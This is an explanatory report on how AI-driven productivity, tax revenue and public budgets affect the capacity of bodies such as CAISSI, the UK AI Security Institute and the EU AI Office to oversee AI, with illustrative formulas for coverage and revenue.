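# How AI Productivity Affects Governments' Capacity to Oversee AI

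## What overseeing AI takes, and how productivity enters

Governments oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through public bodies that find out what AI developers and users are doing, judge it and act on it. A body's oversight capacity is how much of this work it can do. AI is starting to change that capacity through its effect on productivity, meaning output per unit of input. AI tools may help officials complete more tasks of the same quality in a year, and a more productive economy may yield more tax revenue to pay officials. But AI may also reduce revenue from taxes on wages, raise the pay of the experts whom regulators need, increase the number of systems that need oversight, and give finance ministries a reason to cut staff. Which of these effects is largest is an empirical question, and the evidence on some of them is limited.

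### The work and the bodies that do it

Overseers gather information, test models, write rules, investigate suspected breaches and enforce the law. Few bodies do all of it.

The main AI testing body in the United States is CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI is responsible for running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a focus on cyberattack and on biological and chemical weapons. It also helps industry write voluntary standards. Companies take part by agreement, and the agreements NIST announced in May 2026 allow the centre to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the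 day, before their public release.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Cabinet Office, not a regulator. Its staff test leading models before and after release and study how to make them safer.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal powers. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, against providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes its authority over those models as exclusive. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office started with formal requests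 for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates the first of these to 24 August.

Ordinary sector regulators, such as bank supervisors and medicines agencies, oversee the use of AI in the industries they already regulate. In the EU, national authorities oversee AI systems outside the AI Office's remit, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A country may assign the checks on banks or police forces to a separate authority. Some AI oversight also relies on older laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of the social network X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images appeared there and raised questions about X's AI tool, Grok.

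### What the work needs

Overseeing AI takes money, people, expertise, tools, access to information, legal authority and independence. None of these substitutes well for another. For example, an agency needs biologists to test for biological-weapons risk and lawyers to defend a fine in court, and having more of one does not make up for lacking the other.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has nearly everything it needs to oversee AI except a right of access to models. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and priority use of publicly funded supercomputers. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In autumn 2026, the White House reportedly asked American labs to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access took 17 days to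 resume, even though AISI had its staff, money and computers throughout.

The AI Office has the access rights that AISI lacks, but few people to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

CAISI has gaps in its authority and independence. The US framework for testing frontier models is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finalised it in August without publishing it. A bill to establish the centre in law cleared the House science committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of the centre's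 senior officials to the White House, where they would work under two of the president's technology and cyber officials. The official reason, it reported, was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That may be true, and testers may well have more influence when they work close to decision-makers, but they also have less room to report unwelcome findings.

It has become harder for Congress to provide that room. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* against the ninety-year-old arrangement that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). The head of a new American AI regulator would presumably lack that protection. A regulator can be independent of the president without being independent of the companies it oversees, and vice versa.

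The clearest example of what happens when legal authority is missing came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what leaves the country, to force the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The restriction ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) treats this as a patch, of the kind governments use when they rely on laws written for other purposes. The paper similarly argues that an industry-run AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves, would lack force without statutes behind it. FINRA works, to the extent that it does, because it enforces statutes that Congress passed and because a government agency supervises it.

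### Capacity and the will to use it

A government body's capacity is what it could do, whether or not ministers want it to. AI productivity affects capacity much more directly than it affects what ministers want.

In late 2026, the British government had plenty of will to oversee AI. On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, pointed to new money in the Budget, and called for an international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage their risks. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, but announced no new power to compel access to a model. AISI therefore still depends on the companies' goodwill, as it did during the 17 days.

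Another difficulty is that a government may want several things from one body. CAISI's duties, for example, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so a larger budget could pay for more testing or for more of that work.

Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* for getting better AI into the US government, but concedes that poor judgement, polarisation and short-sighted incentives also determine how well a government responds. Better software does not fix those problems. Still, capacity and political will affect each other. Budgets are political choices, so a government with little will to oversee AI will have little capacity to do so after a few years. And a government that cannot test a model may never find out that it has a reason to act.

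### The coverage ratio

A small formula helps to keep the effects of AI apart. Call the coverage ratio C the oversight work that a body can complete in a year, divided by the work that arises:

C = (B × a) / (w × W)

B is the body's yearly budget and w is the cost of one staff-year, so the body can afford B/w staff-years. Multiplying B/w by a, the number of tasks one person completes in a year, gives the number of tasks the body can complete. C is that number divided by W, the number of tasks that arise. The body keeps up when C = 1, but when C is below 1, some models go untested and some complaints go unread.

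The ratio is an explanatory device. No agency publishes it, and the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose an oversight body has a budget of 20 million and each staff-year costs 200,000, so it can afford 100 staff-years. At 10 tasks per staff-year, it completes all 1,000 tasks that arise, and C is exactly 1. Now suppose AI tools raise output per person by 30%, while competition for experts raises the cost of a staff-year by 20%, the spread of AI raises the workload by 50%, and the budget stays the same.

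| | At the start | After the changes | With a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, B | 20 million | 20 million | 27.7 million |
| Cost of a staff-year, w | 200,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Staff-years, B/w | 100 | 83.3 | 115.4 |
| Tasks per staff-year, a | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| Tasks completed | 1,000 | 1,083 | 1,500 |
| Tasks that arise, W | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Coverage ratio, C | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

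C falls to 0.72, and the budget has to rise by about 38% to bring it back to 1. The body in the middle column is more productive than it was and completes more tasks, 1,083 compared with 1,000. An annual report could present that as a success, even though 417 tasks now go undone, up from zero.

The change in coverage depends only on the growth factors: 1.3 / (1.2 × 1.5) = 0.72. To hold coverage steady, the growth factors for budget and productivity, multiplied together, have to equal the product of the other two, which here is 1.8. With a flat budget, output per person would have to rise by 80%, but it rises by only 30%.

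AI affects every term. Growth and tax revenue affect B, as does a legislature's view of what officials can now do without. The market for AI experts affects w, officials' own tools affect a, and the companies' productivity affects W, since firms that build and deploy faster create more to inspect. The terms also affect one another. For example, if output per person rises by 30%, nothing else changes, and the legislature takes the whole gain as savings, it can cut the budget by about 23% and the body will complete the same 1,000 tasks as before.

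A rise in *a* is not automatic either. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, draws on studies of digital government to argue that the benefits of AI in a public office depend more on changing routines, structure and culture than on installing the software.

The formula has important limits. It treats the whole budget as pay, although testing frontier models also takes a lot of computing. It counts every task equally, though missing one dangerous model may be worse than missing a hundred late filings. It also ignores quality, so an inspector who doubles a by skimming will raise C. W depends on what the law requires. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Such a delay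 would reduce W and so improve the ratio without making any regulator more capable.

The formula also leaves out access, authority and independence. Oversight needs all three, and raising output per official doesn't provide any of them. Even a testing body with a C of 2 can't test a model that the company withholds. If it does test the model and finds a serious fault, it must be free to report the fault, and someone must have the power to order a remedy.

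### Remedy for weak government, or a further strain on it

The hopeful view is that AI could help government with complexity, a problem it had long before AI. Caputo traces the trouble back to the railways. New technology calls for expert agencies, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. The law therefore requires records, reasons and procedures, which pile up until the agencies are slow as well as hard to understand. The recent revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles took three years and 700,000 public comments to change a single number. Earlier office technology produced more paper for the same few experts to read. Caputo argues that AI can reduce the complexity itself by translating technical material, identifying the assumptions behind a conclusion, and letting a judge or a congressional aide easily ask questions about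 an enormous file. Agencies would get faster, and their own overseers would see more of what they do. Vaintrob imagines similar gains closer to AI oversight, such as NIST testing new systems rapidly and export-control officials monitoring compliance automatically. These are still proposals, and Caputo says that even the basic version would need legal safeguards and testing in each field.

The first of two worries is that AI will advance faster than governments can respond. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham read in Parliament from a letter in which AISI wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though AISI said it was highly uncertain about this. Rapid progress hurts even a well-staffed regulator, because extra staff can shorten the time needed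 to gather evidence but cannot eliminate it. Xavier discusses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts early may lock in a bad rule, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

The other part is that AI weakens government's own capacity, and much of the support for this comes from the hopeful authors. Caputo notes that American agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in the same two years that the government was shedding expert staff. Vaintrob warns that officials who rely on AI may become less able to oversee the companies that sell it.

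The disagreement is about how agencies adopt AI as well as what the technology can do. Caputo and Vaintrob both think AI could make government much more capable, but that the United States could end up with a weaker government and none of that gain. On their accounts, the outcome depends on whether agencies keep people who can check the tools, and on when they start using AI. Vaintrob argues that slow adoption can be risky because pressure to automate keeps building. An agency that has held off may have to adopt AI in the middle of a crisis, with little time for testing and no staff who know the systems.

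## Whether AI-driven growth raises government revenue

The budget B in the coverage ratio comes from tax revenue, which AI affects only through a chain of steps, and some of the gain can be lost at each step. When firms and workers use AI, productivity rises if it saves them time or improves what they make. Output then rises too, provided that the people and machines it frees are put to other use. The extra output becomes income, as wages or profits, which governments tax at quite different rates.

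### From AI use to output

In September 2026, 30% of British businesses reported using at least one type of AI, up from 15% two years before, according to the *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent budget forecaster. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that American firms are adopting AI quickly but that most use it lightly or not at all. They judge that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity growth so far, and think the recent pickup in American productivity probably has older causes.

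The OBR looked for the effects of AI in British industry data and reached no firm conclusion. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, compared with 1.3% a year in the period before. But it also picked up in hotels and restaurants, from a fall of 3.3% a year to growth of 3.2%, so the faster growth in information and communication may not be due to AI.

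So far AI has affected GDP mostly through the building of data centres. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and that investment in computers and related equipment rose by 37.4%. This investment adds less to growth than its size suggests, because much of the equipment comes from abroad and GDP counts only what a country produces itself.

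Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates how much the data-centre buildout has raised GDP after subtracting imports. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending above that trend had reached 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, and found that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying stock market boom, which makes shareholders spend more, raises the estimate to about 0.6%.

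These are effects on demand, and the estimate leaves out any gain in productivity. The effects could also reverse: Furman reckons that if the building stopped and the stock market gains vanished, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. One weakness of the model, as Furman notes in *What If?*, is that it tends to show small responses, partly because its numbers come from calmer times. Even so, the true effect would have to be many times larger to change the budget much. Federal revenue is about 17.5% of GDP, so an economy that is 0.6% larger brings in extra tax of roughly 0.1% of GDP, compared with a federal deficit of 5.8% of GDP.

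Lasting revenue growth depends on productivity, and productivity forecasts vary widely. The OBR expects AI to add 0.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth by the medium term. Sustained for ten years, that would make the economy about 2% larger. The Congressional Budget Office, or CBO (2026), which forecasts for the US Congress, estimated in February that generative AI would add roughly 0.1 points a year.

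Estimates of AI's productivity gains differ largely because economists disagree about how many tasks AI can affect. The OBR's July 2026 long-term report, *Fiscal risks and sustainability*, cites cautious estimates below 0.2 percentage points a year and optimistic ones as high as 0.8. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known cautious paper, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its estimate leaves out tasks that AI has become able to do since then. The OBR's own figure, from November 2025, has the same problem to a lesser degree.

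Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a calculation that works backward from AI firms' investment plans to the productivity gains that would justify them. If the firms are investing rationally, productivity in the AI sector should rise by about 170%, and GDP in 2030 should be 5 to 58 percentage points higher. The brief treats 5 points as the most useful figure and says that even this needs strong assumptions. The largest is that the firms are right about their own prospects, so a finance ministry can't use the calculation to check whether they are.

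The OBR estimates that if British productivity growth were 0.5 percentage points a year higher than forecast, government borrowing could be about £50 billion lower by 2030-31. If growth were 0.5 points lower, borrowing could be £40 billion higher. In proportion, the 0.2 points that the forecast already includes for AI are worth roughly £16 to £20 billion a year, though this is probably a little high because the OBR expects the boost to build up gradually. The government is on course to meet its main budget rule by only £15 billion, so most or all of that margin would disappear if the AI gain did not happen.

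### When income moves from wages to profits

Governments usually take a larger share of wages than of profits. A simple formula shows why that matters:

R = Y[tL × s + tK × (1 − s)]

Government revenue from taxes on labour and capital income equals national output multiplied by the average tax rate on all income. That average rate depends on the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. When labour income is taxed at a higher average rate than capital income, the average rate on all income falls as the labour share falls.

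Suppose the tax rate is 0.30 on labour income (tL) and 0.15 on capital income (tK), the labour share starts at 0.57, and AI then raises output by 10%. The tax rates are invented.

| | Output, Y | Labour share, s | Tax rate on capital, tK | Revenue, R | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 23.6 | |
| Labour share holds | 110 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 25.9 | +10% |
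| Labour share falls | 110 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 24.8 | +5% |
| Labour share falls further | 110 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 23.6 | 0% |
| Labour share falls and profits escape tax | 110 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 22.0 | −7% |

If the labour share drops to 0.50, the government loses half of the revenue gain but still collects 5% more than before. Revenue falls below its starting level only if the labour share drops below about 0.43.

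The last row is more worrying. If companies book some of their AI profits abroad, so that the effective tax rate on capital drops from 15% to 10%, revenue falls by 7% even though the economy has grown by 10%. The OBR lists this among the risks to Britain. A country that buys most of its AI from foreign companies is presumably more exposed to this risk than the country where those companies pay their taxes.

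In a scenario from the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), AI cuts wages and salaries from about 40% of GDP now to 20% by 2075-76. (The usual labour share is higher, around 55%, because it includes employers' social contributions and the income of the self-employed.) Taxes take an average of 46% of wages but only 27% of profits, so each point of GDP that moves from wages to profits reduces tax revenue by 0.19 points of GDP. Revenue ends up at just under 35% of GDP, nearly 4 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

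That scenario holds GDP constant, but an AI that could halve the wage share would surely raise output as well. In the same report, the OBR's higher-productivity scenario has GDP almost 17% above the baseline by 2075-76. The OBR does not combine the two scenarios, but doing so gives revenue about 5% above the baseline after inflation, even though taxes would take a smaller share of GDP.

It is also unclear whether the labour share will fall. In Acemoglu's account, which the OBR follows, the labour share tends to fall when AI does work that people used to do and to rise when AI creates new work for people. When AI makes existing workers more productive, pay and returns to capital both rise, so the share could move either way. The OBR estimates that over ten years AI could replace the work of about 10% of the British labour force and assist another 30%. Britain's labour share has been roughly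 stable since the mid-1980s, even as computers and the internet spread. The OBR says its scenario is near the upper end of what economists have considered.

### Korinek and Lockwood on the erosion of two tax bases

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider a more extreme case, in which machines can do nearly all economically valuable work. They argue that governments would then lose their two main tax bases, one after the other.

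Revenue from labour taxes falls first. In their model, capital receives a share α of output and workers receive the rest, 1 − α, so even a tax that took all wages could raise no more than 1 − α of output. As AI replaces workers and α approaches 1, this limit approaches zero.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments turn to consumption taxes. People can spend only what they earn or already own, so a consumption tax at a constant rate amounts to a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. If wages disappear, people still spend from their wealth, so the tax still raises revenue. It also does little to discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

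In the second stage, consumption taxes fail too. Autonomous AI systems would by then produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources, for instance to build more computing capacity. A sales tax would collect nothing from this use because no person would be buying anything. The government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to harvesting because taking too much now leaves less to take later. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%.

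Korinek and Lockwood's remedies depend on the stage. Before either stage arrives, governments could set up public funds that invest in AI companies, encourage those companies to promise a share of any exceptional profits, and get better at collecting consumption taxes. In the first stage, they could tax AI services when households buy them, perhaps by the token, the unit of text a language model processes. Korinek and Lockwood would keep taxes on computing power and robots for the second stage, because earlier they would mostly discourage useful investment.

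Korinek and Lockwood disagree with some economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) about capital taxes. *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of Artificial Intelligence to Humanity* (2024), an article by IMF staff reprinted by Global Issues, calls for stronger taxes on capital income to protect the tax base as labour's share declines. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between two parts of that income. Investors need a normal return to make an investment worthwhile, so taxing that return reduces investment. Economists call anything above the normal return a rent, and in principle a government can tax rents heavily without deterring investment. The two are hard to tell apart, since a very high profit may only be the reward for a very risky investment.

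This analysis is theoretical, and Korinek and Lockwood give no dates. They accept that mass displacement is uncertain because people may still want some things made by other people. The second stage hardly matters for budgets over the next few years. The first could matter well before it is complete, because a tax system that relies on wages starts to lose revenue relative to GDP as soon as the labour share falls.

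### How far would the labour share have to fall?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, believes that the danger is overstated. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* starts with US tax revenue of about $4.7 trillion, a labour share of 57% and an average tax rate on labour income of 17%, and assumes that GDP grows at its average rate for 2004 to 2024. If the labour share holds, revenue rises to about $4.9 trillion after a year. Revenue would fall below $4.7 trillion if the labour share dropped to roughly 52%.

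A five-point fall in the labour share in one year would be extraordinary, since the US share mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023. Even then, growth would make up the lost revenue within another year unless the share kept falling. ITIF finds that the labour share would have to fall to about 21% for revenue to be below its starting level after ten years.

Some of ITIF's assumptions weaken its own case. Its calculation treats income that moves from labour to capital as untaxed. If capital income were taxed at even half the rate of labour income, each lost point of labour share would reduce revenue by half as much, and the share would have to fall to about 48% in a year before revenue dropped.

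But ITIF also measures revenue without adjusting for inflation, which helps its case a great deal. A rise from $4.7 trillion to $4.9 trillion is about 4%, roughly twice as fast as the American economy normally grows after inflation. The government's costs rise with inflation too. With real growth of 2% a year and ITIF's other numbers unchanged, revenue after inflation would fall if the labour share dropped by only about two points in a year, to 55%. Over ten years, the threshold would be about 39%, rather than 21%.

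Even 39% is far below anything in the historical record, so ITIF is probably right that federal revenue will not shrink soon. Its case for relying on that record is less convincing. ITIF expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology, but Korinek and Lockwood are writing about machines that could do the new jobs too. ITIF's optimism looks sound unless such machines arrive, in which case we can infer little from seventy years of stable labour shares.

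ITIF also warns that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI and in research. Korinek and Lockwood agree about taxes on normal returns, at least while people still do much of the work. They disagree with ITIF about whether governments should prepare for a fall in the labour share. The preparations they propose would cost fairly little, and some, such as a better-run consumption tax, would be useful even if the labour share never changed.

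### Could AI help to collect more tax?

AI might also raise revenue without economic growth, by helping tax authorities collect what taxpayers already owe. A tax authority can use it to compare returns with bank and company records, choose which cases to audit, and spot invoices that do not match. The gain cannot exceed the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay.

People sometimes credit the IMF with an estimate that better tax collection of this kind could raise 1.3% of GDP, but that attribution is unconfirmed. The figure's size is also a reason for caution. In Britain, it would be about £41 billion a year, at least twice the rough value of AI's whole effect on productivity in the official forecast. An estimate that large needs details of the countries, taxes and tools it covers.

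The government's plans may already include some of the gain. The Office for Budget Responsibility's forecast assumes that Britain's tax gap will shrink over the next five years, after being broadly flat. If AI helps the tax authority achieve that, it will only bring in revenue the government has already planned for. Taxpayers and their advisers can also use AI, and some will use it to pay less tax.

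### What else the money has to pay for

Governments may face some of the costs of AI before they receive the revenue. If AI puts people out of work, governments will pay for benefits and retraining at once, as the OBR notes, while the productivity gains build up over years. Public bodies also have to buy AI systems and train people to use them before the systems save any time.

Debt interest is a bigger claim on government revenue. The British government spent £39 billion on it in 2019-20 and £109 billion in 2025-26, and the OBR expects £160 billion in 2031-32. If interest rates were one percentage point higher than forecast, the government would borrow about £16 billion more, enough to cancel most or all of AI's expected contribution. Other rich countries have the same problem. According to the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026), governments are replacing old, cheap debt with new debt at much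 higher rates, and long-term rates in advanced economies are at their highest in decades.

The AI boom may be making this slightly worse. Furman points out that the American economy was already at full employment, with inflation above target, when spending on data centres picked up. In those conditions the Federal Reserve responds to extra demand by raising interest rates, which increases borrowing costs for the government, the largest borrower.

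Ageing populations also put pressure on public budgets. In the OBR's July projections, spending on the British state pension rises from 5% of GDP in 2030-31 to 9% by 2075-76, and health spending rises by another 5 percentage points of GDP. The government has since announced reforms that should significantly reduce the projected pension spending. In the United States, CBO projects that Social Security, Medicare and interest payments will push federal debt from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036. This projection already allows for faster productivity growth from AI.

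Public pay rises too, because more productive private firms can pay more. Public employers have to keep up or lose staff, even if their own work has become no faster. An inspection that still takes two days, for example, costs more because the inspector is paid more. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Under the revenue formula, the government can sometimes afford more officials when pay lags behind output, even though its revenue grows less. If output and pay both rise by 10%, the labour share stays at 0.57 and revenue rises by 10%. The government can then afford exactly as many officials as before, because each costs 10% more. If output rises by 10% but the labour share falls to 0.50 because pay fails to keep up, and everyone keeps their job, revenue rises by only 5%. Average pay falls by 3.5%, however, so the government can afford about 9% more officials.

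If the labour share instead falls to 0.50 because fewer people have jobs, and those still employed earn 10% more, the government can afford about 4.5% fewer officials, before paying anything to the unemployed. Changes in employment may therefore matter more for public staffing than changes in the labour share. These results don't fully apply to AI experts, whose pay depends on what AI companies offer them.

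In the OBR's projections, the benefit of growth to public finances depends heavily on public pay and on what voters expect. British government debt reaches about 180% of GDP by 2075-76 in the higher-productivity scenario, compared with 300% in the baseline. This scenario assumes that staff pay and benefits rise with earnings but that the rest of day-to-day spending gets no extra money from the growth. If total spending excluding interest keeps its usual share of GDP instead, debt ends up only a little lower than in the baseline. This second assumption fits the past better, because outside crises British governments have spent between about 35% and 45% of GDP since the Second World War, however fast the economy grew.

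Revenue can therefore rise while departments get less money. The OBR expects British government receipts to rise from 41.4% of GDP this year to 42.9% in 2031-32, while spending by departments falls from 21.5% to 20%. CBO projects a similar squeeze on the US programmes that Congress funds year by year. In Britain, departments without special protection would need another £11 billion in 2031-32 to avoid cuts after inflation.

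## How much money reaches the bodies that oversee AI

Government revenue barely limits AI oversight, because the bodies that do it cost so little. CAISI gets about $10 million a year from a US federal government that collects more than $5 trillion. Britain's science and technology department planned to give AISI £60 million a year (DSIT 2025), about 0.005% of public revenue. Even the modest AI productivity gain in Britain's official forecast, worth perhaps £16 to £20 billion a year, would pay for AISI more than 250 times over. Without that gain, Britain would have a serious budget problem but could still afford AISI.

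Legislators and ministers compare AISI and CAISSI with whatever else is in the same bill or department rather than with all public spending, and the amounts are tiny by that measure too. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) would provide $77.3 billion for the group of agencies that includes CAISSI. CAISSI's $10 million is 0.013% of that. AISI's share of DSIT's research budget is larger, at about 0.4%.

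The House bill would raise funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, by $215 million, to $450 million. That increase would fund CAISSI at its present level for 21 years. The bill cuts other agencies, including $142 million from the government's trade-promotion agency, and the committee explained that it was reserving increases for key national interests such as countering China. Some of the bureau's new money may well go to AI oversight, since the government used export controls against Anthropic in June. But the committee clearly could have funded a much larger CAISSI.

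### CAISSI's budget in Congress

Congress approved "up to $10 million" for the centre for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) gives the same figure in a letter to congressional appropriators, co-signed by some two dozen other organisations. According to the letter, the $10 million came out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement, which was part of a NIST total of $1.85 billion.

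*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out the administration's request to raise CAISSI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. It does not explain why the starting figure is $11.0 million when Congress had set a ceiling of $10 million. The most likely reason is that the two figures cover different funds. Congress set aside one sum for the centre, and NIST may be including other laboratory money that it spends there. The difference is small compared with the proposed increase of $17 million.

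The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, to $854 million, while raising CAISI's share of it from about 0.5% to 3.3%. Not all of CAISI's new money would pay for testing. Gates and Szakal also list faster American innovation and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" among its purposes.

The House committee proposed more money for NIST as a whole than the administration had requested, but slightly less for its laboratories. It restored $175 million for a programme that advises small manufacturers, which the administration wanted to abolish, and added $275 million for projects that Congress selects. The laboratory programmes, which include CAISSI, would get $725.4 million, which is $118.5 million less than in 2026. CAISSI could then get its $17 million only if other laboratory work received less. The House and Senate each write their own version and then have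 to agree on one. In November, a month into the new fiscal year, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year.

NIST can't easily make up the difference by itself. Under the House bill, an agency must notify the appropriations subcommittees at least 30 days before it increases an existing activity's funding by more than $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less. For a $10 million centre, both limits come to $500,000, roughly the cost of two or three experts. The rules cover money from fees as well as taxes.

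The separate bill to establish CAISSI in law would authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Appropriators would still have to provide the money, and the amount is less than the administration has requested. The bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient". He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million and another to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman also supported a larger sum, but wanted to settle the number later to avoid endangering the bill.

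Obernolte said it was not yet possible to know how much money CAISSI needs. He has a point, because no one has published an estimate of how many models the centre should test, how thoroughly, and at what cost. Legislators therefore have little evidence for choosing among $10 million, $20 million, $28 million and $100 million, which makes it easy to delay the decision. Saxena reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

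### AISI and the British regulators

AISI is far better off, although its budget was due to shrink. In October 2025, DSIT planned to give it £66 million in 2025-26 and £60 million in each of the next four years to "maintain current operations". With inflation at 2%, £60 million in 2029-30 would buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025-26. The field AISI studies was likely to grow enormously over the same period.

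A year later the government changed its mind. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI for testing, research and technical standards. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) also describes a new National Agentic Security Unit, with £40 million to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

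AISI's yearly budget depends on how long the £120 million has to last. The Treasury gave only a total for AISI, though it gave a yearly figure for another item in the package, £10 million a year for work on AI and jobs. If the money is spread evenly over the last three years of DSIT's plan, AISI's budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. Over four years, it would rise to £90 million a year. If AISI received all the money in a single year, its budget would rise to £180 million and then drop back to £60 million, which would be a poor way to build a staff.

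ABC News reports that CAISSI's allocation is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. This appears to use AISI's old budget of £60 million. That is about $80 million, or eight times CAISSI's $10 million, at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. With £100 million a year, AISI would have more than 13 times as much as CAISSI, or just under 5 times as much if Congress gave CAISSI the full $28 million.

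The timing supports the view that political choice matters more than revenue. AISI got its extra money in a Budget that was under strain. According to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government expects to pay an average of £14 billion a year more in debt interest than it expected in the spring. It also found £2.6 billion for a one-off payment towards household energy bills, enough to run AISI at its planned level for 43 years. The United States had faster growth and most of the leading AI companies, but its centre had $10 million. One Budget can't prove much about how governments behave, but this one suggests that AI overseers don't have to wait for AI to enlarge the economy before they get more funding.

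Older regulators have not done as well. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that several of them told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 about the resources they lacked. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. One is the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, including when an employer or a public body discriminates by using software. Its budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, when this was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said that inflation had made this equivalent to a 35% cut. Restoring the lost value would take about an extra £9 million a year.

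The regulators said that the law was largely adequate for dealing with discrimination by AI, but that a lack of staff and money held them back. Much of their enforcement therefore begins only after someone has reported harm. The committee had reason to discount the claim about money a little, because regulators nearly always tell legislators that they need more, but the commission's budget freeze is documented. AISI has the opposite problem, since it has money but can't compel a company to do anything.

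The witnesses preferred a coordinating body to a single AI regulator, because AI is used in every sector and sector regulators know their own fields. Coordination also needs staff, which AISI's funding does not pay for, and Stephenson asked for funding that would let regulators work together.

### The AI Office's 36 people and the call for 160

The figure people usually quote for the EU is a headcount, which they sometimes apply to the wrong group. The 36 people Stan counted in August worked in the AI Office unit that evaluates models. The whole office is larger because it also promotes AI research and coordinates policy. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech business site, treats these 36 as the whole team enforcing the AI Act at EU level. That probably understates the staff available, since a case against a company would also need lawyers and others from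 outside the unit. But 36 is the better number for judging how much model testing the EU can do.

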